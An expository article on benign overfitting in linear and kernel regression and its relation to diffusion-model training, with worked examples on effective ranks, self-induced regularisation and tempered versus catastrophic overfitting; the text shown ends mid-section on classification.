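# Benign overfitting in supervised learning and its absence in diffusion models

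## What are overfitting and diffusion models?

Overfitting happens when a statistical model fits the chance features of its training data as well as the underlying pattern, and then does badly on new data. Many large neural networks fit every training example, including the errors, and still predict new cases well. This is called benign overfitting, and it contradicts the long-held view among statisticians that a model that fits noisy data perfectly will do badly on new data. Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images, sound and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Engineers train them with the same architectures and optimisers as ordinary predictors, and with a loss that looks like regression, so it was natural to suppose that they overfit benignly too. In 2025 and 2026, several groups examined whether they do.

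### Regression, label noise and the perfect fit

Supervised learning starts from examples with answers attached. In regression the answer is a number. A training set holds n pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i might be d measurements of a flat (floor area, age, distance to the station) and y_i the price it fetched. The usual assumption, which Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, also adopt, is

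y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i

Here f is the true relation between measurements and price, and ε_i is a random error that averages zero and does not depend on x_i. Two flats with identical measurements can sell for different prices because their errors differ. These errors are the label noise, and v is their variance.

Training picks a function g that makes the average squared error on the n pairs small. That average is the training error. The quantity of real interest is the test error, the average squared error on new pairs from the same source, and it splits neatly in two:

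test error = average of (g(x) − f(x))² + v

The cross term drops out because the error ε in a new label is independent of g and has mean zero. No g can predict ε, so the test error is at least v, and it equals v only when g = f.

Training error has no such floor. A flexible enough function can interpolate the data, meaning that it passes through all n points and has zero training error even though every label contains noise. The true f would have a training error of about v, so an interpolating model can only reach zero by fitting the noise.

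Whether a model can interpolate depends mostly on its size. A linear model with p features has p weights, so fitting n labels exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns. When p exceeds n, there are usually infinitely many solutions, which agree on the training data but can differ elsewhere. A model with more adjustable parameters than an exact fit requires is called overparameterised. The parameter count is only a rough guide, though. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give the example of the curves sin(ax), which have one parameter, a, but can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of points, if the points are suitably placed.

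### The classical expectation, and random labels

Classical learning theory therefore works with capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. Its central theorem, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), states that with enough data, every function in a class of finite capacity has a training error close to its test error, so a low training error indicates a low test error. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows. Textbooks advise choosing a class of intermediate size, because one that is too small misses the pattern and one that is too large fits noise, which gives a U-shaped curve of test error against class size. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) contrasted this advice with the practice at the time, which was to train very large networks until they interpolated, or fit the training data exactly. It also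 introduced "double descent", a second fall in test error as models grow past the point of exact fit.

Such guarantees are impossible for classifiers that interpolate noisy training data. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new cases. A classifier with zero training error then has a gap of at least q between training and test error, however much data it is trained on. As Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, no bound on the gap can be smaller than q.

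An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made researchers confront this issue. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The random labels had no relationship to the images for a network to learn. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off. An MLP is a plain fully connected network.

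| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks fitted random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and then did no better than chance (10 per cent) on new images. So none of them has low capacity in any useful sense. The same networks also fitted the true labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 50 to 86 per cent. Neither capacity nor the safeguards against overfitting can explain that spread. Adding random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's accuracy only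 from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, an Inception network fitted about 95 per cent of a million random labels spread over a thousand categories.

The result of Zhang and colleagues doesn't contradict the classical theorem, which gives a guarantee only for simple classes of models. It shows that the theorem can't explain why their networks generalise. As they corrupted a larger fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily to 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing.

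### Turning data into noise and back

Unlike a supervised model, a generative model is trained on unlabelled examples x_1, …, x_n from an unknown distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a model distribution close enough to the real one that new draws from it look like new data. Each example is a list of d numbers. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072.

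A diffusion model gets there by way of noise. The noising process takes an example x and mixes it with Gaussian noise:

x_t = α_t x + σ_t z

where z is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and t is the noise level, also known as diffusion time. One common schedule is α_t = e^(−t) and σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t). At t = 0.1 the image keeps about 90 per cent of its amplitude and the noise has variance 0.18. At t = 3 only 5 per cent of the amplitude is left, and the result is hard to tell from pure noise. Noising involves no learning at all.

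We write p_t for the distribution of x_t when x comes from the true data distribution. At t = 0 it is the data distribution, and as t grows it smooths out into a single Gaussian. The score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is the gradient of the logarithm of this density. At each point in space, it is a vector pointing in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at x is −x.

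The score matters because it is the only unknown in the reverse process. Work by Anderson in 1982 showed that one can run the noising backwards, provided one has the score at every noise level. With the schedule above, a small backward step of size h is

x_(t−h) ≈ x_t + h (x_t + 2 ∇ log p_t(x_t)) + √(2h) z′

with z′ a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. So generation starts from pure noise and repeats three small operations: scale up a little, move along the score, add a little new randomness. Adding noise while trying to remove it may look perverse. It is there because the forward process was random, and with it the backward process passes through exactly the same distributions p_t in the opposite order, arriving at the data distribution. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, whose recipe became the standard one, used a thousand steps. Implementations usually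 stop at a tiny positive noise level, not at zero.

### Learning the score by guessing the noise

Nobody has the true score, since nobody has the data distribution. The way round this is a fact that statisticians know as Tweedie's formula. In the present notation it amounts to

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E[z | x_t] / σ_t

The right-hand side is the average noise, negated and divided by σ_t, where the average is over all the clean examples and noise draws that could have produced this particular x_t. Learning the score is therefore the same as learning to predict the added noise, which regression can do because it estimates averages.

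Ho and colleagues turned this into a short training loop. Each step picks a training image and a noise level at random, draws z, forms x_t, has the network predict z from x_t and t, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error. The theory gave the error at each noise level a different weight, but they found that dropping these weights worked better. In their set-up, this reduces the emphasis on very small noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the change cut the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group (lower is better), from 13.51 to 3.17.

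For a single noise level and a network s that outputs the score directly, the denoising score matching loss is

L(s) = average of ‖s(x_t, t) + z/σ_t‖²

Up to a factor of 1/σ_t² this is the noise-prediction error. The loss one would really like to minimise is the squared distance to the score, the average of ‖s(x_t, t) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖². The two differ by a constant that does not involve s. To see it, insert the score into the first expression and expand the square. Given x_t, the score is the mean of −z/σ_t, so the cross term averages zero, just as it did in regression, and what remains is

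L(s) = squared distance to the score + the leftover variance of z/σ_t given x_t

The leftover variance plays the same role as v in the regression formula, and it can be large. If the data are standard Gaussian, the best possible noise prediction at t = 0.1 still has an error of about 0.82 per coordinate, while always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The raw diffusion loss is therefore a poor guide to how good the learned score is.

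The loss and score described so far use the true distribution and are called the population loss and the population score. Training has only the n examples, so it averages over them instead, which gives the empirical loss. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) sets out both versions. The empirical denoising loss also equals a squared distance plus a constant, but the distance is now to the empirical score, which is the score of the noised training set. The empirical score therefore minimises the empirical loss exactly. The noised training set is distributed as a mixture of n Gaussians, one centred on each α_t x_i.

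Another choice is the number m of noise draws for each training example. With m = 1, the case that *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) writes out, each example gets a single fixed z, so the training set is n inputs with n targets, as in ordinary regression. As m grows without limit, the training loss averages over all possible noise. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) covers the whole range between these two cases. Real training draws fresh noise at every step, so it is close to the unlimited case.

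Fitting the training objective exactly then differs slightly from interpolation in regression. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that the averaged loss cannot reach zero, because the added noise is continuous and several examples could always have produced the same x_t. This hardly matters in high dimension. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that when n and d are large and comparable, the leftover variance in the empirical loss is exponentially small in d. Training examples lie so far apart that x_t almost determines which example produced it, and the noise can then be found by subtraction.

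### Three things called noise

So far, "noise" has meant several things. Label noise is error in the training answers in a supervised problem. It comes with the data, nobody can remove it from a given training set, and it should not affect a good predictor's answers to new questions.

Diffusion training deliberately adds Gaussian noise to the data. The engineer samples this noise, knows its exact value, and can easily sample more. The noise-prediction loss uses the noise as its target.

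The data also contain random variation, such as the differences between faces or between breeds of dog. Statisticians often call this noise too, but a generator has to reproduce it, so a model that produced only one flawless average face would have failed. Marion and Wu accordingly split success into novelty, meaning that the outputs are not copies of training examples, and fidelity, meaning that they follow the true distribution. A model needs both, since pure static is perfectly novel and copies of the training set score high on fidelity.

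Regression under squared error estimates the average answer for each input. For the flats, that is the mean price given the measurements, and the spread around that mean doesn't matter. Generation aims to reproduce the whole distribution, including the spread. Diffusion models do this through many regressions, one at each noise level, in which the network predicts only the mean noise given x_t. Going from pure noise to the average clean image in one step would give a grey blur, the mean of all the data. Diffusion models instead take many small steps and add fresh randomness in each, which turns the averages into one particular face.

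## How can a model fit noisy labels and still predict well?

When a model interpolates noisy labels, the noise affects its weights. How much this increases test error depends on which weights are affected and how much they contribute to predictions on typical new inputs. In linear regression, both can be worked out algebraically, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) uses this to establish when an interpolating model comes close to the best achievable test error.

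### The shortest exact fit

Suppose that each input x is a list of p numbers, each averaging zero, and that its label is y = x·θ* + ε. Here θ* holds the p true weights and ε is label noise with variance v. Put the n training inputs into the rows of a matrix X and the n labels into a vector y. With p larger than n, infinitely many weight vectors θ satisfy Xθ = y. Bartlett and colleagues studied the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator:

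θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The shortest interpolating weight vector is a natural choice because gradient descent started from zero converges to it, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always such a combination. Only one interpolating vector has that form. Every other interpolating vector equals this one plus a component perpendicular to all the training inputs, which makes the vector longer without changing any training prediction.

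The weights θ̂ are also the limit of ridge regression as its penalty shrinks to zero. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, κ‖θ‖². The penalty is the standard protection against overfitting because it keeps the weights small and prevents an exact fit. Here κ is zero, so any protection has to come from the data.

### The cost of the signal and the cost of the noise

Substituting y = Xθ* + ε into the formula gives

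θ̂ = Pθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, with P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The matrix P projects onto the span of the training inputs. Because ε averages zero, the excess test error (the test error minus its floor v) splits into two parts with no cross term:

excess error = average of (x·(θ* − Pθ*))² + v · tr(C), with C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and tr(C) is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. The first part would remain even if the labels were noiseless, because the n examples contain no information about the directions in which none of them varies (the null space of the data), and θ̂ has no component there. The second part is the error the model would make if the true weights were zero and it had fitted pure noise.

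### Effective ranks

Whether tr(C) is small depends on how the inputs' variance is spread across directions. We can rotate the coordinates so that the p features are uncorrelated, and sort them by variance, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_p. The rotation preserves lengths, so it doesn't change the shortest fit. An error e in the weight on direction i then adds λ_i e² to the test error. The noise therefore does little harm if most of it goes into the weights on directions where the inputs barely vary.

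Set aside the k strongest directions and write S_k for the total variance of the rest. Bartlett and colleagues measure how many directions the rest amounts to with two "effective ranks":

r_k = S_k / λ_{k+1}

R_k = S_k² / (λ_{k+1}² + … + λ_p²)

Both ranks equal p − k if the remaining p − k variances are all equal, and both are close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the others combined. In general, r_k is at most R_k. The index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1 that depends only on how prone the inputs are to extreme values. Informally, k* is the number of strong directions one must remove before the remaining data is effectively high-dimensional relative to the number of examples.

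Let G be the n × n matrix of inner products between the weak parts of the training inputs, meaning their components in the weak directions. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's weak part, which is about S_k. The other entries are inner products between different inputs, and their terms nearly cancel when there are many weak directions of similar variance. So G is roughly S_k times the identity matrix. Bartlett and colleagues prove that once r_k ≥ bn, all n eigenvalues of G lie within a constant factor of S_k, with high probability. The noise's contribution to the test error then follows in two steps.

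In the strong directions, XXᵀ is the strong part plus roughly S_k times the identity. The same matrix appears in ridge regression on the k strong features with penalty κ = S_k/n. The model estimates k weights from n examples, and as in ordinary least squares, each weight adds about v/n to the error, for a total of about v·k/n.

In the weak directions, the weight on direction i is about the inner product of ε with the n training values in that direction, divided by S_k. Its average square is nλ_i v/S_k². Multiplying by λ_i and adding up over the weak directions gives v·n/R_k. Altogether,

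noise cost ≈ v (k*/n + n/R_k*)

Bartlett and colleagues proved that the excess error from noise is, with high probability, at most a constant times this expression and, on average, at least a smaller constant times it. If k* exceeds a fixed fraction of n, or if no k qualifies, the excess error is at least a constant times v. The lower bound shows that having more parameters than examples isn't enough for this estimator to predict well, and that it needs many more weak directions than examples. The proof assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components without heavy tails.

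Many weak directions help with the noise, but fitting the signal well requires their total variance to stay modest. In the same theorem, the bound on the signal part grows with r_0/n, so the total variance of the inputs must be small compared with n times the largest single variance. The two conditions are hard to meet together in an infinite-dimensional space with fixed variances. Bartlett and colleagues show that if λ_k falls like k^(−α) (ln(k+1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the variances barely converges. The conditions are much easier to meet in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n, where a few strong directions plus a small, equal amount of variance in every direction are enough.

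### Five strong directions and 100,000 weak ones

Take n = 1,000 examples, 5 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001. The weak variances add up to S_5 = 10. Up to k = 4 the effective rank r_k is no more than 15, because λ_{k+1} is still 1. At k = 5 it leaps to 10/0.0001 = 100,000, a hundred times n. R_5 is also 100,000. So k* = 5 (provided b is below 100), and the formula gives

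v (5/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = v (0.005 + 0.01) = 0.015v

The theorem holds only up to unspecified constants, so the figure is worth checking directly. For Gaussian inputs, the squared length of each input's weak part is 10, give or take 0.04, and the inner product of two different weak parts is about ±0.03. The eigenvalues of G run from about 8.1 to 12.1, so ten times the identity is a fair approximation to G.

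The strong weights then match those of ridge regression with a penalty of 10/1,000 = 0.01, so each is multiplied by 1/1.01, a reduction of about 1 per cent. The penalty comes from the many weak directions and is not added explicitly. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this effect self-induced regularisation, as distinct from implicit regularisation, which is gradient descent's tendency to find the shortest solution. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) gives an equation for a more precise value. With no explicit penalty, the self-induced penalty κ is the number for which the terms λ_i/(λ_i + κ) add up to n. Here κ = 0.00995, with the five strong directions contributing 4.95 to the sum and the weak ones 995.05.

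Direct calculation also confirms the test error due to noise. The weak weights are about X_weakᵀε/10, and their squared length averages 100v. A new input has variance 0.0001 in each weak direction, so these weights add 0.01v to its test error. The five strong weights add the other 0.005v.

At training input i, the weak part of the model contributes almost exactly ε_i, the full label error. At a new input, its contribution has a standard deviation only a tenth of that of the label noise. The new input is nearly at right angles to all 1,000 training inputs in the weak directions, so each label error adds only a tiny, random amount to the prediction, and these amounts mostly cancel. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes this as the difference between the information a model stores about the noise and the part that shows up in its predictions.

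Suppose the five true strong weights are 1, the true weak weights are 0, and v is 1. Shrinkage then adds 5 × 0.01² = 0.0005 to the test error and noise adds 0.015, for a total of about 1.016. The lowest possible error is 1, and always predicting zero would give 6. Ordinary least squares on the five strong features would give 1.005, slightly better than 1.016, but it requires knowing in advance which five features matter.

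The signal bound of Bartlett and colleagues is much too loose to show this. It is proportional to √(r_0/n), which is about 0.12 here, times the squared length of the true weights. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, found the right size. Up to constants, the signal part is

(signal lost in the weak directions) + (sum over the strong directions of θ_i*²/λ_i) × (S_k/n)²

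The second term is the 0.0005 above. The first term is a limitation because the model learns almost nothing in the weak directions, so any true signal there adds to the test error. Benign overfitting works when the strong directions hold nearly all of the signal.

### The same problem with too few weak directions, or too many

If there are only 1,000 weak directions and everything else stays the same, their total variance is 0.1, and r_5 = 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, which is exactly n. Since b is above 1, no k meets the condition, so by the theorem the harm is at least a constant times v.

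The actual harm is much worse than that. Fitting the five strong weights uses up five of the 1,000 equations, leaving 995 equations for 1,000 weak weights and little freedom in choosing an exact fit. For Gaussian inputs, the average harm from noise when fitting N equations with P equally strong unknowns is vN/(P − N − 1), which here is 995v/4, or about 250v. With 100,000 weak directions, the same formula gives 995v/99,004, the 0.01v found above.

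The error from label noise blows up because G is no longer close to a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvalues now range from almost zero to 0.4, and the formula for θ̂ divides by them. Fitting a label error along an eigenvector with a tiny eigenvalue therefore takes very large weights, which also distort predictions on new inputs. Increasing the variance in the 1,000 directions doesn't help. If each has variance 0.01, the total is 10 again, but r_5 is still 1,000 and the error from label noise is still about 250v. This is the peak of the double descent curve, where the model has only just enough parameters to fit the data.

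Too many weak directions also hurt prediction, because the penalty grows with their total variance. The table shows the three cases, again with five true strong weights of 1 and v = 1.

| Weak directions (variance 0.0001 each) | r_5 | Shrinkage of strong weights | Error from shrinkage | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | almost none | almost 0 | about 250 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
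| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the noise is harmless, but the model loses half the signal. Tsigler and Bartlett show that in such cases the best explicit penalty can be negative, which offsets some of the penalty that the weak directions add.

The conditions seem to apply beyond regression with squared error. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification*, studied two classes of points with some training labels flipped. When the classes are very far apart, their bounds imply that overfitting is benign under the same conditions on the variances as in regression.

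### A smooth part and spikes

The linear example suggests how to picture the whole fitted function, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin write as a sum, f̂ = f̂_0 + Δ. The first part is a simple function that predicts well. The second is "spiky", meaning that it equals the error f̂_0 leaves at each training input and is close to zero almost everywhere else. Anyone could add such spikes to a good predictor by hand to make it fit the training data exactly, but surprisingly the shortest exact fit has this form without being designed to.

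A simple case is an old method of local averaging, which predicts the label at x by a weighted average of the labels of nearby training points. If the weight goes to infinity as the distance to a training point goes to zero, the average must pass through every training label. The width of the neighbourhood still controls how much averaging happens a short distance from each training point, so the method can fit every noisy label and yet learn at the best possible rate for functions of a given smoothness. The training error is zero whatever the width, so it can't be used to tell whether a given width is good.

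Tsigler and Bartlett illustrated the same thing with a minimum-norm fit. They fitted cosine waves cos(x), cos(2x), cos(3x) and so on to 60 points on an interval, with labels equal to cos(3x) plus noise of standard deviation 0.4. The fit was good with three waves but swung wildly with 50. With 2,000 waves of equal size, the curve passed through every point but was close to zero in between, so it lost the signal there as well as the noise. They then divided the mth wave by m, which makes the high frequencies weak directions. The curve still passed through all 60 points, but now it followed cos(3x) and fitted the noise with the high frequencies.

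Kernel regression behaves this way without any such design. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs, and a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, f̂(x) = c_1 K(x, x_1) + … + c_n K(x, x_n). The predictor fits the training labels y exactly when c = K⁻¹y, where K is now the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs. Kernels matter for neural networks because very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training behave like kernel predictors, as Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues note.

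The key fact about kernels in high dimension comes from El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*. Consider a kernel of the form K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), where h is a smooth curved function such as the exponential, and suppose that n and d are large and comparable. Scale the data so that the average variance per coordinate is 1. For two different inputs, x·x′/d is then close to zero, typically of order 1/√d. For an input with itself, it is close to 1. Near zero, h is well approximated by a straight line, h(0) + h′(0)a. So every entry off the diagonal of the kernel matrix is nearly linear in x·x′/d, but the diagonal entries are larger than the line predicts by

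γ = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)

El Karoui proved that, apart from a constant added to every entry, the matrix is close to h′(0)XXᵀ/d + γI. The quadratic term is the hard part of the proof because n² tiny errors could add up to a large one, but he showed that together they only add another constant to every entry.

The term γI has the same form as a ridge penalty, so solving for the weights c gives the same answer as linear ridge regression with a penalty set by γ, even though the kernel fit has no explicit penalty and passes through every label. At a new input, every x·x_i/d is near zero, so the curved part of h adds almost nothing to the linear ridge prediction. At a training input x_j, the curved part adds γc_j, which is exactly the ridge fit's residual and the height of the spike.

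With the exponential kernel, a new input rarely meets a spike. The curved part at similarity a is e^a − 1 − a. At the training point, where a = 1, it equals γ = e − 2, or about 0.718. At a = 0.5 it is 0.149. With 3,072 independent coordinates, two unrelated inputs have a similarity of around 0.018, and the curved part there is 0.00016. Each spike is a smooth bump that counts as narrow only because other inputs are so far away in high dimension.

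*Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) turned El Karoui's approximation into a bound on test error. A linear kernel has no curvature, so its self-induced penalty γ is zero, and the bound on the error from noise can become very large when the data has small eigenvalues. A curved kernel has a positive γ, which limits the error from noise but increases the error on the signal. The paper illustrates this with a calculation using five examples per dimension. When the data's variance was concentrated in a few directions, γ was 0.005, and the bounds were 14.3 for the error from noise and 0.08 for the error on the signal. When the variance was spread widely, γ was 0.75 and the bounds were 0.19 and 1.62. These are upper bounds, so only the direction of the trade-off deserves much trust.

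They also trained kernel ridge regression to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using the standard MNIST dataset. For nearly all pairs, the test error was lowest with no explicit penalty. This is good evidence that exact fitting can be harmless on real images. It is weaker evidence about fitting noisy labels, because few MNIST labels are wrong.

The theory's assumptions limit where it applies. El Karoui pointed out that his approximation depends on data vectors being almost orthogonal to one another, which real data may not be. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues doesn't cover kernels because it assumes features built from independent components, which kernel features are not. Tsigler and Bartlett relaxed that assumption, but *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (2023) notes that their result still excludes many common kernels. The paper derives bounds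 for a wider class and finds the same self-induced penalty there.

In low dimensions, the bumps of an ordinary kernel are wide compared with the gaps between training points, so they interfere with new predictions. *Mind the spikes* (2023) avoids this by adding a small multiple ρ of a very narrow kernel to a smooth one. The narrow kernel adds roughly ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix on the training points and almost nothing elsewhere. The interpolating fit therefore behaves like ridge regression with penalty ρ away from the training points and jumps to the label at each one. With suitable choices of ρ and the narrow kernel's width, the fit's test error approaches the best possible as the number of training points grows, even in a fixed number of dimensions.

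The number of training points, n, limits what the smooth part can learn. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues note that when n is comparable to d, kernels of El Karoui's type can learn only the linear component of the true function. With n of order d², they can also learn the quadratic component, and so on for higher degrees. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), the rest of the true function adds in full to the test error. The model still fits that part at the training points using the spikes, as it does for the label noise.

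## When does fitting noise do harm even in supervised learning?

The example with five strong directions was favourable because it had 100,000 weak directions for 1,000 examples, the true relation was exactly linear, and the test inputs came at random from the same source as the training inputs. Changing any of these conditions can make fitted noise harmful.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

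*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as n grows while the problem, including d, stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the test error tends to v, the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the test error settles at a finite value above v, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the error rate of random guessing.

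Many theorems on benign overfitting require the number of samples n to be smaller than the dimension d. But real datasets grow in n while d stays fixed. For example, a collection of photographs can grow from a thousand images to a billion with the same number of pixels in each.

Kernel regression can show all three behaviours. It amounts to linear regression on features derived from the kernel, and the variances λ_i of those features determine the outcome. With κ again the self-induced penalty, let L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) be the share of the signal in direction i that the model learns. These shares add up to n. The test error is then approximately

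(v + lost signal) × n / (n − ΣL_i²)

The lost signal vanishes as n grows, so the outcome depends on the fraction on the right. If the variances fall very fast, nearly every share is close to 1 or 0, so the squares add up to almost n and the fraction becomes very large. If the variances fall slowly, most of the total of n comes from many tiny shares with negligible squares, and the fraction stays near 1. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, the squares add up to about 15, so the fraction is 1,000/985, or 1.015, which matches the extra error of 0.015v from noise.

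| Overfitting | Variances λ_i | Test error for large n | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1/(i (ln i)^β), β > 1 | v | no standard kernel |
| Tempered | i^(−α), α > 1 | αv | Laplace, very wide ReLU networks |
| Catastrophic | i^(−ln i) or faster | unbounded | Gaussian |

The Laplace kernel, e^(−‖x−x′‖/w), has α = 1 + 1/d, so fitting the noise adds v/d to the test error however many examples there are. Here d is the dimension of the surface the data lie on, which for images may be far below the number of pixels. The Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance, so its variances fall faster than any power of i. A fixed ridge penalty makes either kernel benign, but the fit no longer interpolates. The kernel in *Mind the spikes* interpolates benignly in fixed dimension, but only because its shape changes as n grows.

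The formula comes from non-rigorous methods in statistical physics, so simulations are an important check on it. Mallinar and colleagues drew inputs from a sphere, gave them labels of pure noise, and found the predicted behaviour in all three cases. The Gaussian kernel's error took longer to diverge in higher dimensions.

They also trained Wide ResNets, a standard type of neural network for classifying images, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When training continued until the networks interpolated, the test error rose with the fraction of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as n grew. This extends the result of Zhang and colleagues by showing that more data doesn't remove the damage. A small network couldn't even learn a constant function from slightly noisy labels.

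Early stopping prevented most of this. In a regression task whose true answer was always 1, the test error came close to v early in training. Once the training error dropped below v, the network could reduce it further only by fitting noise, and the test error rose until it levelled off. The datasets were small and medium-sized, but the results suggest that interpolating networks usually show tempered overfitting.

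### Too few dimensions

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that no choice of kernel width makes fitting noise harmless for the Laplace kernel when the input dimension d is fixed and odd. They assumed a smooth true function on a ball, inputs spread over the whole ball, and labels equal to the truth plus or minus 1 at random. With probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, the excess error stays above a positive constant for every width, even one chosen after seeing the data. They expect the same for even d.

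The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. Neighbouring training points are about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the fitted function is smooth on the scale of the gaps. It differs from the true function by exactly 1 at every training point, so it must also differ by a sizeable amount throughout a small ball around most of them. There are about n such balls, each with volume of order 1/n, so together they fill a fixed fraction of the space. If the kernel is much narrower, the fitted function drops towards zero between the points. Its root-mean-square size is at most 82 per cent of the true function's, so it loses part of the signal.

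High dimension helps because halving the gaps between examples in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many of them. That is eight times as many in three dimensions, but an infeasible number in 3,072.

Benign overfitting still requires many weak directions when the size of the weights is measured differently. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives conditions for benign overfitting by the shortest fits under other norms, and in one of its main settings the weak directions must far outnumber the examples. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) also splits the space into a few strong directions and a large weak part that absorbs the noise, and assumes that the two parts of each input are independent.

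### When the true relation is not linear

The theory of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) drops this assumption. Each input has a few strong coordinates x_s, which can have any distribution, and a very large number of weak ones. The weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, which is the ideal case for fitting noise with little effect on predictions. Let ℓ_i be the length of the weak part of input i.

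1. Pick any strong weights w. They leave a residual y_i − x_s,i·w at each training example, and the weak weights have to supply exactly that amount.
2. Since the weak parts are perpendicular, each residual needs its own piece of weak weight, pointing along that example's weak part. To produce a residual r_i, the piece must have squared length r_i²/ℓ_i².
3. The shortest exact fit therefore uses the w that minimises the sum of r_i²/ℓ_i², plus ‖w‖², which becomes negligible as n grows.
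4. This is least squares with unequal weights. An example with a long weak part is cheap to fit, so it has little influence on w.

The best linear predictor minimises the unweighted error, while the minimum-norm fit converges to the minimiser of a weighted error. If the true relationship is linear, the weighting does no harm, because the same coefficients are right for every input. If it is curved, the best straight line depends on how much weight each input gets, so the minimum-norm fit generally converges to the wrong line.

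Shamir gives an example without any label noise. The strong coordinate x_1 is uniform between −a and a, the label is e^(x_1), and the weak part has a squared length of about e^(x_1). For a = 1, the best line through the origin has a slope of 3/e, or about 1.10, and a test error of 1.41. In the weighted problem, the factors e^(x_1) cancel, leaving the average of x_1, which is zero. The shortest fit therefore converges to a slope of 0, which ignores the strong coordinate, and a test error of 1.81.

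The harm depends on ℓ_i varying with the input. With independent Gaussian weak coordinates, all the ℓ_i are nearly equal, and the shortest fit finds the best line even if the true function is curved. Shamir's conclusion that benign overfitting "should not be expected in general" therefore concerns data whose weak parts differ in size in a way related to the signal. The theorem also requires many dimensions. In its standard Gaussian example, p must grow faster than n³.

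Fitting noise exactly can also do harm because different losses can lead to the same fit. An exact fit has zero training error under both squared and absolute error, and gradient descent from zero reaches the same minimum-norm fit with either. But the best prediction is the mean label under squared error and the median label under absolute error. These differ when the label noise is skewed, so the same fit can't be optimal for both.

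### Why classification is more forgiving

Gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector w for which y_i(x_i·w) is at least 1 on every training example, with labels y_i of ±1. Shamir shows that this classifier's strong weights approach the minimiser of the average of max(0, 1 − y x_s·w)²/ℓ². This average still weights examples unequally, by 1/ℓ², but that matters less because a classifier only needs to get the sign right.

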